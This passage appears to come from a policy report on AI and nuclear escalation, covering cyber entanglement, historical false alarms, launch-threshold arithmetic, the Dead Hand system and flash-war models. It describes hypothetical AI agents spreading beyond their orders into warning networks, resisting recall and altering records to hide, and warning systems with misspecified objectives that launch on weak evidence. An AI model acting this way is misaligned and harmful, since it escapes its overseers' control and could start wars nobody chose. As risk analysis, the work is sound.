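Stray malware becomes a nuclear danger when it reaches systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that strategists call entanglement. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that aircraft and missiles able to carry either kind of weapon make it hard to keep conventional and nuclear networks separate. Malware can still infect a network that has no connection to any other.

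The overlap also gives militaries a reason to attack systems near the nuclear ones. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) describes plans by China, Russia and the United States to attack an enemy's sensors and communications in a conventional war. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups.

During a regional war, an AI agent sent into a rival's supply network might follow a shared connection and, without its owners asking it to, leave a copy of itself on a ground station that handles missile warnings. The copy may do nothing there, but when the rival finds it, leaders may have to decide on a response before engineers can work out its purpose. Even proof that the copy could only spy would do little to reassure them, because at least some of their defences would have failed and an attacker could use the same vulnerability.

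A rival's fears depend on how confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Acton thinks that China or Russia would worry about a disarming strike, in which the United States destroys most of their nuclear weapons and shoots down the rest. A cyberattack couldn't permanently disable a nuclear arsenal, but it might delay retaliation while missiles hit the launchers. A government that believes this is happening has a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive. It might instead conclude that Russia was blinding its warning system ahead of a nuclear attack. Its 2018 nuclear policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

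Most governments would probably try something less drastic first, such as moving mobile missiles out of their bases. They might also give more officers the authority to launch, or remove electronic locks that they fear a hacker could jam. These steps protect the deterrent, but they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

The rival may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. According to the White House official Richard Clarke, the government "assumed" that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers in the United States, Canada and Israel.

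The crisis is harder to defuse if a state cannot recall its agent. When human hackers go too far, their government can order them out, and the rival can see them leave. If a leader promises on the hotline that the intrusions will end but the agent keeps spreading, the promise will look like a lie. The leader could truthfully say that nobody controls the agent, but a state preparing a disarming strike would also want its rival to believe that.

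The danger also depends on which network the agent ends up in. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the risk of inadvertent escalation is highest in networks with a few large hubs that serve both kinds of forces. Modern warning systems have many sensors, so losing one does little harm, but the sensors send their data to a few processing centres. She considers false data the most dangerous kind of attack on these centres. Small alterations could lead operators to distrust everything on their screens, and an agent might cause this just by altering records to hide itself.

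### Reasons to doubt the nuclear route

The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* acknowledges that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack nuclear command systems, but stresses how hard it is to gain remote access and keep covert control. A copy that arrives by accident would be even less likely to do anything useful to an attacker. This difficulty reduces the risk of sabotage more than the risk of misunderstanding, because a misunderstanding only requires the rival to find the copy in an alarming place.

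States have also attacked shared systems without starting a nuclear war. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* makes this point about weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and adds that entanglement may help keep the peace, because leaders may decide that attacking such systems is too risky. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to expect a disarming strike from it. Entanglement deters only an attacker that recognises the shared system and cares about the consequences of attacking it. An agent that has never learned what the ground station does, or whose objective ignores the risk of war, will not be deterred.

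### Which advantages defenders keep as AI improves

Defenders have advantages even against a capable agent. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours the defence and nine that it favours the attack, and asked how better AI would affect each. He found no single answer, because AI strengthens some arguments on both sides and weakens others.

Defenders' most lasting advantage is probably their control over how their networks are designed. They decide which machines connect to which, and they can keep a dangerous system off the network altogether. Better AI could give a small water company defences that only large firms can afford today. It could also help programmers write software that is provably free of certain flaws, which would leave even a superhuman attacker with fewer ways in. But engineers have to make sure a security update doesn't break anything, so installing it often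 takes much longer than writing it, and a fast attacker can exploit the delay.

Defenders can also watch everything on their own networks, although they currently record far more than anyone can read. AI can read more of it but can also be fooled, and Lohn notes that more capable AI systems have historically been harder to secure against deception. Skilled attackers may also know a network better than the people who designed and defend it. Rob Joyce, who once led the NSA's hackers, said his team put in the time to do this.

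Defenders also have an advantage in computing power, which makes the escape that Dubber and Lazar fear more difficult. A defender can run the largest available model on its own hardware, while an intruder must use whatever hardware it can steal or risk detection by sending data to a distant server. This probably makes a hidden global network of top-level agents unlikely for now, but the obstacle shrinks as developers fit more ability into smaller models. Lohn also expects independent agents to be more useful against isolated networks, where human hackers struggle to send instructions.

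Restoring damaged systems limited the cost of NotPetya. Maersk rebuilt its network from a single surviving backup in Ghana. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees flew the hard drive to London (Boing Boing, *The true story of Notpetya*, 2018). This kind of recovery depends on luck, offline copies and people who can run things by hand. An agent that stayed in the network could attack the restored machines again. Lohn warns that AI may weaken the manual fallback if companies remove manual controls or staff forget how to use them.

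The advantages that depend on the attackers being human look weakest. Attacks have usually taken a long time to prepare, and one explanation for Russia's poor results in 2022 is that its hackers got too little notice of the invasion. AI could shorten that preparation considerably. Fear of retaliation also restrains governments and even criminals, but it would restrain an AI agent only if training had made the agent care about retaliation. Schneider finds the variety of nuclear sensors and weapons somewhat reassuring, because an attacker needs a separate way into each. That is hard for a team of people but easier for an agent that can work on hundreds of systems at once.

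### A history of inflated warnings

People have predicted cyber catastrophe for more than 30 years. In the 2025 RUSI commentary *AI and Cyber*, Tom Johansmeyer traces these predictions to a 1993 paper, "Cyberwar is Coming!", and argues that fear of AI is following the same course. He points to Russia's disappointing cyberattacks in Ukraine and the heavy use of "could" and "may" in warnings about AI. He also thinks AI is unlikely to change the balance, partly because defenders will use it too.

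This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that an agent will soon shut down a country. Dubber and Lazar place the lower end of catastrophe at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, and no cyberattack has come close. Much of their own argument is about what could happen. But Johansmeyer's evidence comes from attacks that people planned and ran, and he gives little reason to expect AI to have the same limits. He also wrote before the incidents of 2026. Those incidents caused little damage, so they are much stronger evidence that agents can exceed their orders than that they can cause a disaster.

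A cyber weapon could cause a catastrophe through nuclear command with much less destruction than it would need to cause one by attacking infrastructure, so the mildness of past cyberattacks is weaker evidence against this danger. Johansmeyer's warning about exaggeration also matters more here than he claims, because an exaggerated fear of cyberattack could itself cause a false alarm. Acton argues that a state that expects sophisticated cyberattacks to go undetected may conclude that one is under way even when it has found no sign of an intruder. In a crisis, a government that believes its rival has unstoppable cyber agents could mistake the failure of an ageing computer for the start of a disarming strike.

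## How a deterrence system could treat a false alarm as an attack

Warning computers have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times, and so far people have always found the mistake before anyone launched. A deterrence system that can fire weapons, or advise a leader to fire them, also has to judge such reports. Bad information might mislead it, but it could also correctly put the chance of a real attack at 1% and launch anyway, because its designers set it to treat a missed attack as far worse than a war started by mistake.

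### From the sensor to the launch order

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. The data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, and NORAD passes its assessment to the Pentagon and the nuclear forces. The times below, from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), date from the Cold War because governments keep current ones secret.

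| Step | Time available | Where AI is in use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect launches | 25 to 30 minutes before missiles from the Soviet Union land | Software that recognises faulty sensors |
| Radars confirm them | About 15 minutes before impact, or 3 to 7 for missiles from submarines off the coast | Software that discards false missile tracks |
| Command centres assess the threat | A few minutes, taken out of the warning time | Programs that compare heat signatures with known missiles and combine data from many sensors |
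| The president decides | 3 to 7 minutes | A recommendation from an algorithm |
| Crews launch | Almost at once for land-based missiles | None publicly proposed by the US government |

Most of the entries on AI come from Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). Current American systems are semi-automated, and people still interpret their reports. Northrop Grumman was developing the software to counter false tracks in 2024, and in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a tool that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ask whether an algorithm might recommend a launch.

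If a nearby submarine launched a missile, the president could need the entire warning time to decide how to respond, leaving none to check whether the warning was real. On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, about a missile apparently launched from a submarine off Oregon, which turned out to be a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

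American command centres discuss possible threats in conference calls. The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig describes three levels of call in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). In 1979 and 1980 duty officers held 1,500 to 2,000 calls a year at the lowest level, and fewer than 100 a year concerned a possible threat to North America. Senior commanders join at the next level. The president joins at the highest, and nobody had convened a call at that level before 1980.

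The Soviet Union relied less on warning in deciding whether to launch, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime its missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders took an alarm seriously, they would first send a "preliminary command" that made a launch possible, then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering one. Russia's 2020 doctrine mentions using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data about a missile launch, and a 2024 revision extends this to massive attacks by other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the procedure has not changed much and that the wording may be intended to leave attackers uncertain.

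### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack for a test had somehow fed its data into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounted that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone at three in the morning that 250 missiles were coming, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. One minute before he meant to ring President Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

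Accounts of that night disagree. A later briefing from the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400 and reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019) dates Brzezinski's call to June 1980 instead.

The June alarm began on the 3rd, when a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles from submarines and then, 18 seconds later, 200. A chip worth less than 50 cents was putting 2s into a message that should have contained only zeros. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Data that officers could see directly from satellites and radars showed no attack, and NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first false reading. Eleven minutes after the all-clear, officers still opened a conference call, which lasted 18 minutes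 and which they raised to the second level. During the call, a flying command post took off in the Pacific. According to Podvig, the officers acted this way because they were following checklists, none of which had an option for distrusting the display. He suspects that a polished assessment by an AI would be harder to dismiss than a few random numbers, especially if NORAD didn't know how the AI had reached it.

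On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite centre, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no malfunction. But the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. He reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds as missile launches, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

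Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he may not have saved the world. Podvig thinks that the higher command centres would probably have recognised the error without him. Even if they hadn't, the most they could have done was send the preliminary command, and no explosions would have followed to confirm the attack. The practice of waiting for explosions was at least as important as Petrov's decision, and a state that launches on warning abandons that practice.

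### What an alarm is worth

Petrov considered how likely an attack was before the alarm, as well as what the computer reported. To see how much this matters, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a particular day is one in a million, and that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a billion days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms would be real.

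In general, if p is the chance of an attack, d the share of attacks the system detects and f the chance of a false alarm, then the chance P that an alarm is real is:

P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If a crisis raises p to one in 1,000, P rises to about 91%, so the same alarm from the same sensors now very probably means war. Nobody can measure p, since no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack. An AI would have to base p on a political judgement, its own or someone else's, and an error in that judgement could outweigh any improvement in the sensors.

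The 91% figure also holds only if false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in quiet times. They might well be more common, because in a crisis both sides move missiles, fly unusual routes and jam each other's radars. If f rises tenfold, to one day in 1,000, P falls to about 50%.

One false alarm in 10,000 days is generous to the machines in any case. The United States had serious false alarms on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, three in 210 days. At that rate, with p at one in a million, the chance that an alarm was real would have been about 1 in 14,000. (Those seven months were unusually bad, so the true long-run figure was presumably higher.)

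The same calculation can include Petrov's point about the number of missiles. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing so few missiles is then 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. This cuts the probability that the attack is real from 1% to about 0.02% in peacetime, and from 91% to about 17% in a crisis. An AI could in principle weigh such evidence as well as Petrov did.

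### When a mistaken launch costs too little

Whether to launch depends on more than P. Let B be the loss that a launch averts when the attack is real, and C the loss it causes when the alarm is false. On average, launching averts PB and causes (1 − P)C. A system that minimises expected loss launches when PB is greater than (1 − P)C, which rearranges to:

P > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the system launches above 50%. If C is 100 times B, it launches only above 99%.

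For a state with missile submarines at sea, the harm from launching on a false alarm (C) should be much larger than the benefit of launching during a real attack (B). Launching cannot stop the incoming missiles. It lets the state use land-based missiles that would otherwise be destroyed, and it may hit some weapons the enemy has held back. But the submarines could still retaliate later, so B is only the advantage of retaliating now instead of an hour later. C is large because a launch on a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody had planned.

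A badly specified objective can make failing to answer an attack count as far worse than launching by mistake. Deterrence requires the enemy to expect retaliation, so designers might penalise the system heavily for every simulated attack it fails to answer. They might also count only the missiles fired as the loss from a mistaken launch, because an exercise ends before the other side replies. If the penalty for a mistaken launch (C) is 1/200 of the penalty for an unanswered attack (B), the system launches whenever it puts the probability of an attack above 1/201, or about 0.5%. It would therefore launch on the peacetime alarm, even though it correctly puts the probability of a real attack at only 1%.

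Unlike the computers that gave false information in 1979 and 1980, this system has accurate information and calculates correctly. Even a perfect estimate of the odds would not stop it, so the failure is misalignment. The people who ordered the system would never have accepted a 99% chance of starting a war by mistake.

Better sensors would make mistaken launches rarer, but they wouldn't solve the problem alone. If a system launches on every alarm and has a false alarm on one day in 10,000, it starts a war by mistake about once every 27 years on average. With a tenth as many false alarms, that would fall to about once every 270 years. But P, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack, would rise to 9%, which is further above the system's launch threshold. Worse sensors might prevent the launch, because with a false alarm on one day in 1,000, P would be about 0.1% and the system would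 wait.

The wrong C also makes the system undervalue further checks. Suppose a radar could settle the matter in ten minutes, but the country's own missiles might be destroyed by then. Under the faulty objective, the system fires without waiting if the chance of being too late is above about one half. Five missiles in a crisis gave a 17% chance of a real attack, which is low enough to give a person good reason to hold fire. But it is 34 times the system's threshold, so the system would fire even if it judged the evidence as Petrov did.

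The same objective can do harm in a system that only advises. Such a system also needs a threshold for recommending a launch, and with C at B/200 it would recommend one on the 1% alarm. A president would then have three to seven minutes to reject the advice, and automation bias would make them more likely to accept it.

### How an AI could misjudge the odds

An AI with a sound objective may still get P wrong. Developers have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so they have to train the system on simulations, missile tests and space launches. If half of the training examples are attacks, p is 0.5 in the training data, and the formula gives a P of 99.99% for the alarm whose true P is 1%. Developers can correct for this if they remember to, but they have to guess the true p.

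Their guesses may reflect what their superiors already believe. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. Its bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

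Unfamiliar conditions also cause false alarms. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. In 1995 a Russian radar raised an alarm over a Norwegian research rocket, which was much larger than anything launched from that site before. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators apparently never got the notice. A system trained on past events will handle moon echoes and rockets like Norway's well enough, but its output on the next unfamiliar event may be arbitrary, and nobody will have time to investigate.

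An enemy may also try to deceive the warning system. Researchers have often fooled image-recognition systems with changes that people barely notice, and a state could use similar tricks to hide an attack. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could try to fake an attack. After the false alarms of 1980, two American senators worried that an adversary might feed stray data into the warning system until officers no longer trusted it.

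Finally, an alert's wording can hide how uncertain the detection is. A screen that reads "attack detected" looks the same whether the estimated probability of an attack is 1% or 91%. Scharre and Depp give the example of an algorithm trained to spot missiles being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence, but "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the images may not support.

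### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leaders

A state might still automate because it fears that an enemy will kill its leaders before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to retaliate in that case, and put it on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Blair (1993) described the system to Western readers after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it.

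Perimeter used special rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to missile silos if the enemy had destroyed the normal command links. According to Podvig, the preliminary command also let a reserve command post order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff. How much freedom the post's operators had is unknown. In the version that earned Perimeter the name "Dead Hand", the post would issue the order automatically once all the conditions were met. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss switching this mode on in a crisis and telling the adversary about it. The idea had too little support among the leaders, and the documents indicate that the system never operated automatically, so someone in the bunker would still have had to decide whether to order a launch. Russian officials called Perimeter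 combat-ready in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who are confident of retaliation even if they are killed lose less by waiting, which makes B smaller and so raises the threshold for launching on warning. But Perimeter also added a second set of conditions that could be met by mistake. An accidental explosion during a communications failure would meet some of them, and the outcome would then depend on a few officers who had nobody to consult.

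In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. Submarines already solve much of this problem, because they can retaliate days after an attack. Scharre and Depp want the United States to strengthen such forces and explicitly rule out a dead hand. A country without survivable submarines has fewer alternatives to a dead hand and more reason to fear a first strike.

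### The credibility of a threat nobody can call off

A state might also automate its launch decision to make its threats believable. If two states can destroy each other, neither can easily convince the other that it would use nuclear weapons over a smaller matter, because doing so would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a machine would similarly make a threat more believable by making it harder for the state to back down.

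Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants were told that people would decide whether to launch, while others were told that an AI system would launch automatically and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

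The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. After the vague threat, 35% thought Russian nuclear use likely, compared with 56% after an explicit one. Support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54% to 45% with the explicit threat. When the threat was automated, participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% when the threat was not automated.

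In that study, the treatment group was told explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, left out that statement. People still found the automated threat more credible than the other nuclear threat, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put the scenario to 117 members of Parliament, each of whom saw all three threats.

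| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Reluctance to cross the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by accident | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, or how much they feared an accident. But it made them slightly more reluctant to cross the line, and about 9 percentage points fewer supported doing so. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

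These effects are modest, and the study's design probably overstates the effect of automation, because in a real crisis Putin would have to convince NATO that the system existed, was switched on and had no hidden override. The public also put the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher with automation. That might deter a government from building such a system, or it might be what makes the threat work. Schwartz and Horowitz do not think states should build one, though they find that a state that wants to coerce others has some incentive to.

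That incentive also pushes designers towards the wrong objective. The machine's threat is believable because its objective leaves out the harm from the war that would follow. But a launch on a false alarm would cause the same war, so designers who leave out that harm to make the system carry out its threat can easily leave it out of C as well. They could try to avoid this by building a system that always retaliates, but only when it is nearly certain of an attack. A rival might then hope to escape retaliation by keeping the evidence ambiguous, for instance by jamming the sensors, which would tempt the designers to lower the threshold again.

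### The case for AI in early warning

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that most of the several hundred works on the subject published since 2022 are negative. Yet past false alarms are in some ways a good argument for AI. Test data caused the 1979 alarm, a broken chip caused the June 1980 alarms, and unusual lighting caused the 1983 alarm. Software that looks for faulty equipment might have detected the broken chip at once, because the screens did not match the satellite data or each other.

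Suppose an AI filter removes nine out of ten false alarms but discards 5% of warnings of real attacks. False alarms then occur about once every 270 years instead of once every 27, while the share of attacks that the system detects falls from 99% to 94%. A state whose submarines can retaliate later should accept that trade. Faster analysis could also give a president more time to decide by shortening the minutes that command centres now spend comparing screens, if the government doesn't respond by shortening the whole procedure.

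In 2024 Scharre and Depp argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk if states used it for early warning and to make second-strike forces more resilient, and kept it away from launch decisions. They noted that the United States already requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, to confirm an attack. They asked whether the United States should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data.

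Requiring two warning systems to agree guards well against false alarms as long as the systems are independent. If each raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both do so together on one day in 100 million, and even in peacetime a double alarm is 99% likely to be real. But if one in every 100 false alarms occurs in both systems, a double alarm is only about 50% likely to be real. Two systems trained on the same simulated attacks could easily share that many false alarms.

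Scharre and Depp (June 2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had still made some progress on nuclear uses, such as protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. They also saw modest progress on restraint. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that people must keep control of nuclear weapons.

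AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that AI will never be given the decision to launch, because using nuclear weapons will always be a political choice. It cites a provision in the US defence act for 2025 that calls for a human in the loop. A formal handover looks unlikely in the United States or China at present. Such promises are weaker evidence of what a state would do if it were desperate in the middle of a war, or if it came to believe that its rival's AI had pulled ahead.

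They also leave room for a misaligned adviser. The 2022 American policy requires human involvement in every step essential to advising the president on nuclear use or carrying out the president's decision. Scharre and Depp asked in 2024 whether an officer who simply passed on an algorithm's recommendation to launch would satisfy this requirement, and the policy does not settle the question. If that is enough, a system with C at B/200 could send the president a recommendation to launch on the 1% alarm without anyone breaking the rules.

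## How automated systems can escalate faster than people can intervene

Two automated systems can start a war between their owners even when each follows its orders correctly, because each treats the other's response as a new provocation and responds to it. This differs from the failure of a deterrence system that launches on an alarm with a 1% chance of being real, which has the wrong objective. Trading programs have already escalated in a similar way on the stock market, in an episode that regulators later reconstructed almost second by second.

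### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and by the afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, one large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, then a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, valued the contracts at more than $4 billion. The press widely named the investor as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The firm said in May that it did not intend to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

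The investor left the selling to a program that placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This rule is sensible on a normal day, when heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But on 6 May, many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs hold a contract very briefly before selling it, often to one another. Their trades counted towards the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

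If each contract the program sold changed hands k times within a minute, each sale led to 0.09k more sales in the next minute. If k was above about 11, the selling would grow without any outside help. The real rate varied, and other investors were selling too, but every resale led the program to sell more.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 the program sold about 35,000 contracts for $1.9 billion. *The Flash Crash*, a journal article, quotes official findings that by 2:45:28 buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The price fell 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second, and nearly half of that drop happened in five thousandths of a second.

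At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports its account.

Individual shares went on falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, but the orders moved to other venues that had not slowed. CME Group records that Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares had cost about $40, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the pause in the futures. The price fell that far because some dealers had left token offers at absurd prices in the system, and once the real offers had gone, the programs traded with those. At its lowest the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. It recovered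 most of that within the hour, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The selling program followed its owner's instructions and, as far as anyone has established, most of the other programs followed theirs.

### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, applied the lesson to militaries in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Militaries want faster machines for much the same reason traders do. If their machines interact in ways nobody foresaw, a conflict could escalate out of control into what he called a flash war, and a battlefield has no circuit breaker like the one in Chicago.

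Two navies might be operating in disputed waters, each with an automated system that is allowed to jam, track and fire in self-defence under rules its senior officers have approved. A drone from one side strays close to a ship from the other, and the ship's system jams it. The drone's operators lose contact. Their system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and switches on the radars that guide its missiles. The ship's system is programmed to fire on anything that aims a weapon at the ship, so it fires.

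Human crews would have similar rules but could apply them flexibly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre imagined telling a crew in something like the Cuban missile crisis that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. The order is almost contradictory, but a sensible officer can follow it. Scharre doubts that an AI would reliably understand the consequences as an officer would.

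Whether a flash war would involve misalignment depends on what the systems' owners wanted. If they wanted a system that always hits back harder, it is doing what they intended, and the fault lies in their judgement. But if they wanted to deter attacks without starting a war, and trained the system on a score for battles won, it may have learned to hit back harder because that wins battles. Such a system is misaligned, though its owners might not notice until it faced another like it. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* predicts that the goal of maximising the chance of victory will be a main driver of escalation, since a step that helps to win a battle can widen the war.

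### A simple reaction model

If each response is r times the size of the move before it, then after a provocation of size 1, the nth response has size rⁿ.

At r = 1.2, each response is only 20% bigger than the last move, so no single step looks reckless, but the 26th response is more than 100 times the size of the provocation. Reaching it takes 26 seconds if the two sides respond once a second, and 26 hours if they respond once an hour. At r = 0.9, the exchange dies away. The 26th response is about 0.06 times the size of the provocation, and all the moves together, including the provocation, never add up to more than 10 times its size.

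Speed doesn't affect whether an exchange grows or dies down. With r = 0.9, an exchange between two fast systems dies down in seconds. But speed can leave people no time to notice that r is too high and change it. Suppose leaders need ten minutes to learn of the exchange and stop it. At r = 1.2, the exchange will pass 100 before they can stop it if each response takes less than about 23 seconds.

The two sides needn't have the same multiplier. If one answers with 1.5 times what it suffers and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of moves multiplies the exchange by 0.9, and it fades. If the second side answers with 0.8 times instead, each pair multiplies the exchange by 1.2, and it grows even though the second side always hits back less hard than it was hit. A state can therefore test its own system thoroughly and still not know whether an exchange would escalate, because that also depends on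 the rival's software.

Misperception can also cause escalation. Suppose two automated systems are each ordered to retaliate with 90% of the force they suffered, so that any exchange should die out. If each overestimates the attacks it receives by a third, every reply will be 1.2 times as strong as the attack it answers (0.9 × 4/3), and the exchange will grow. If bad sensors caused the overestimate, it would be a factual error. The problem would be closer to misalignment if each system's objective counted its own state's losses in full but discounted the enemy's, because better sensors would not fix it.

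The model ignores, among other things, that forces run out of ammunition and that real moves don't lie on a single scale. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks new technologies may let a crisis jump between distant rungs of the escalation ladder, which she calls "wormhole escalation". The multiplier can also change, since a government may ignore small attacks and respond to a large one with full force, or do the reverse.

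### Richardson's arms race equations

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who had driven ambulances in the First World War, studied the same kind of feedback between the wars. He treated the arms of two states, x and y, as quantities that drive each other up:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms with a and b represent what Richardson called fatigue, the cost and weariness that hold each state back, and g and h stand for grievances that would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The arms race settles down if ab is greater than kl, so that restraint outweighs reaction, and otherwise it keeps escalating.

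This is the same condition as in the reaction model. The first state stops arming when x = (k/a)y + g/a, so k/a is the share of its rival's arms that it eventually matches. For the second state, that share is l/b. These shares are the two multipliers, and their product is below 1 exactly when ab is greater than kl.

Richardson's version separates reaction (k) from restraint, or fatigue (a), which adds a reason why automation might matter. Suppose both states have k = 0.9 and a = 1, so the multiplier, k/a, is 0.9. If they hand their responses to systems with only three-quarters as much fatigue, a falls to 0.75 and the multiplier rises to 1.2, even though neither side has become more hostile. In people, fatigue comes partly from fear, grief and the cost of the last battle, whereas a machine has only as much restraint as its objective includes.

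Richardson designed his equations for military budgets, which change over years. They fitted European arms spending before 1914 well, but later researchers found much weaker support in other rivalries. The equations are more useful for reasoning about stability than for forecasting.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In both models each side waits for the other to move. But Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how two sides that want peace could attack without provocation. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to.

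The following payoffs, for one of two identical states, give this a form that can be calculated.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −100 |
| State strikes | −20 | −60 |

Peace is the best outcome for both sides. If the rival strikes with probability s, the expected loss is 100s from waiting and 20(1 − s) + 60s, or 20 + 40s, from striking. Striking has the lower expected loss when 100s exceeds 20 + 40s, or when s is above one-third.

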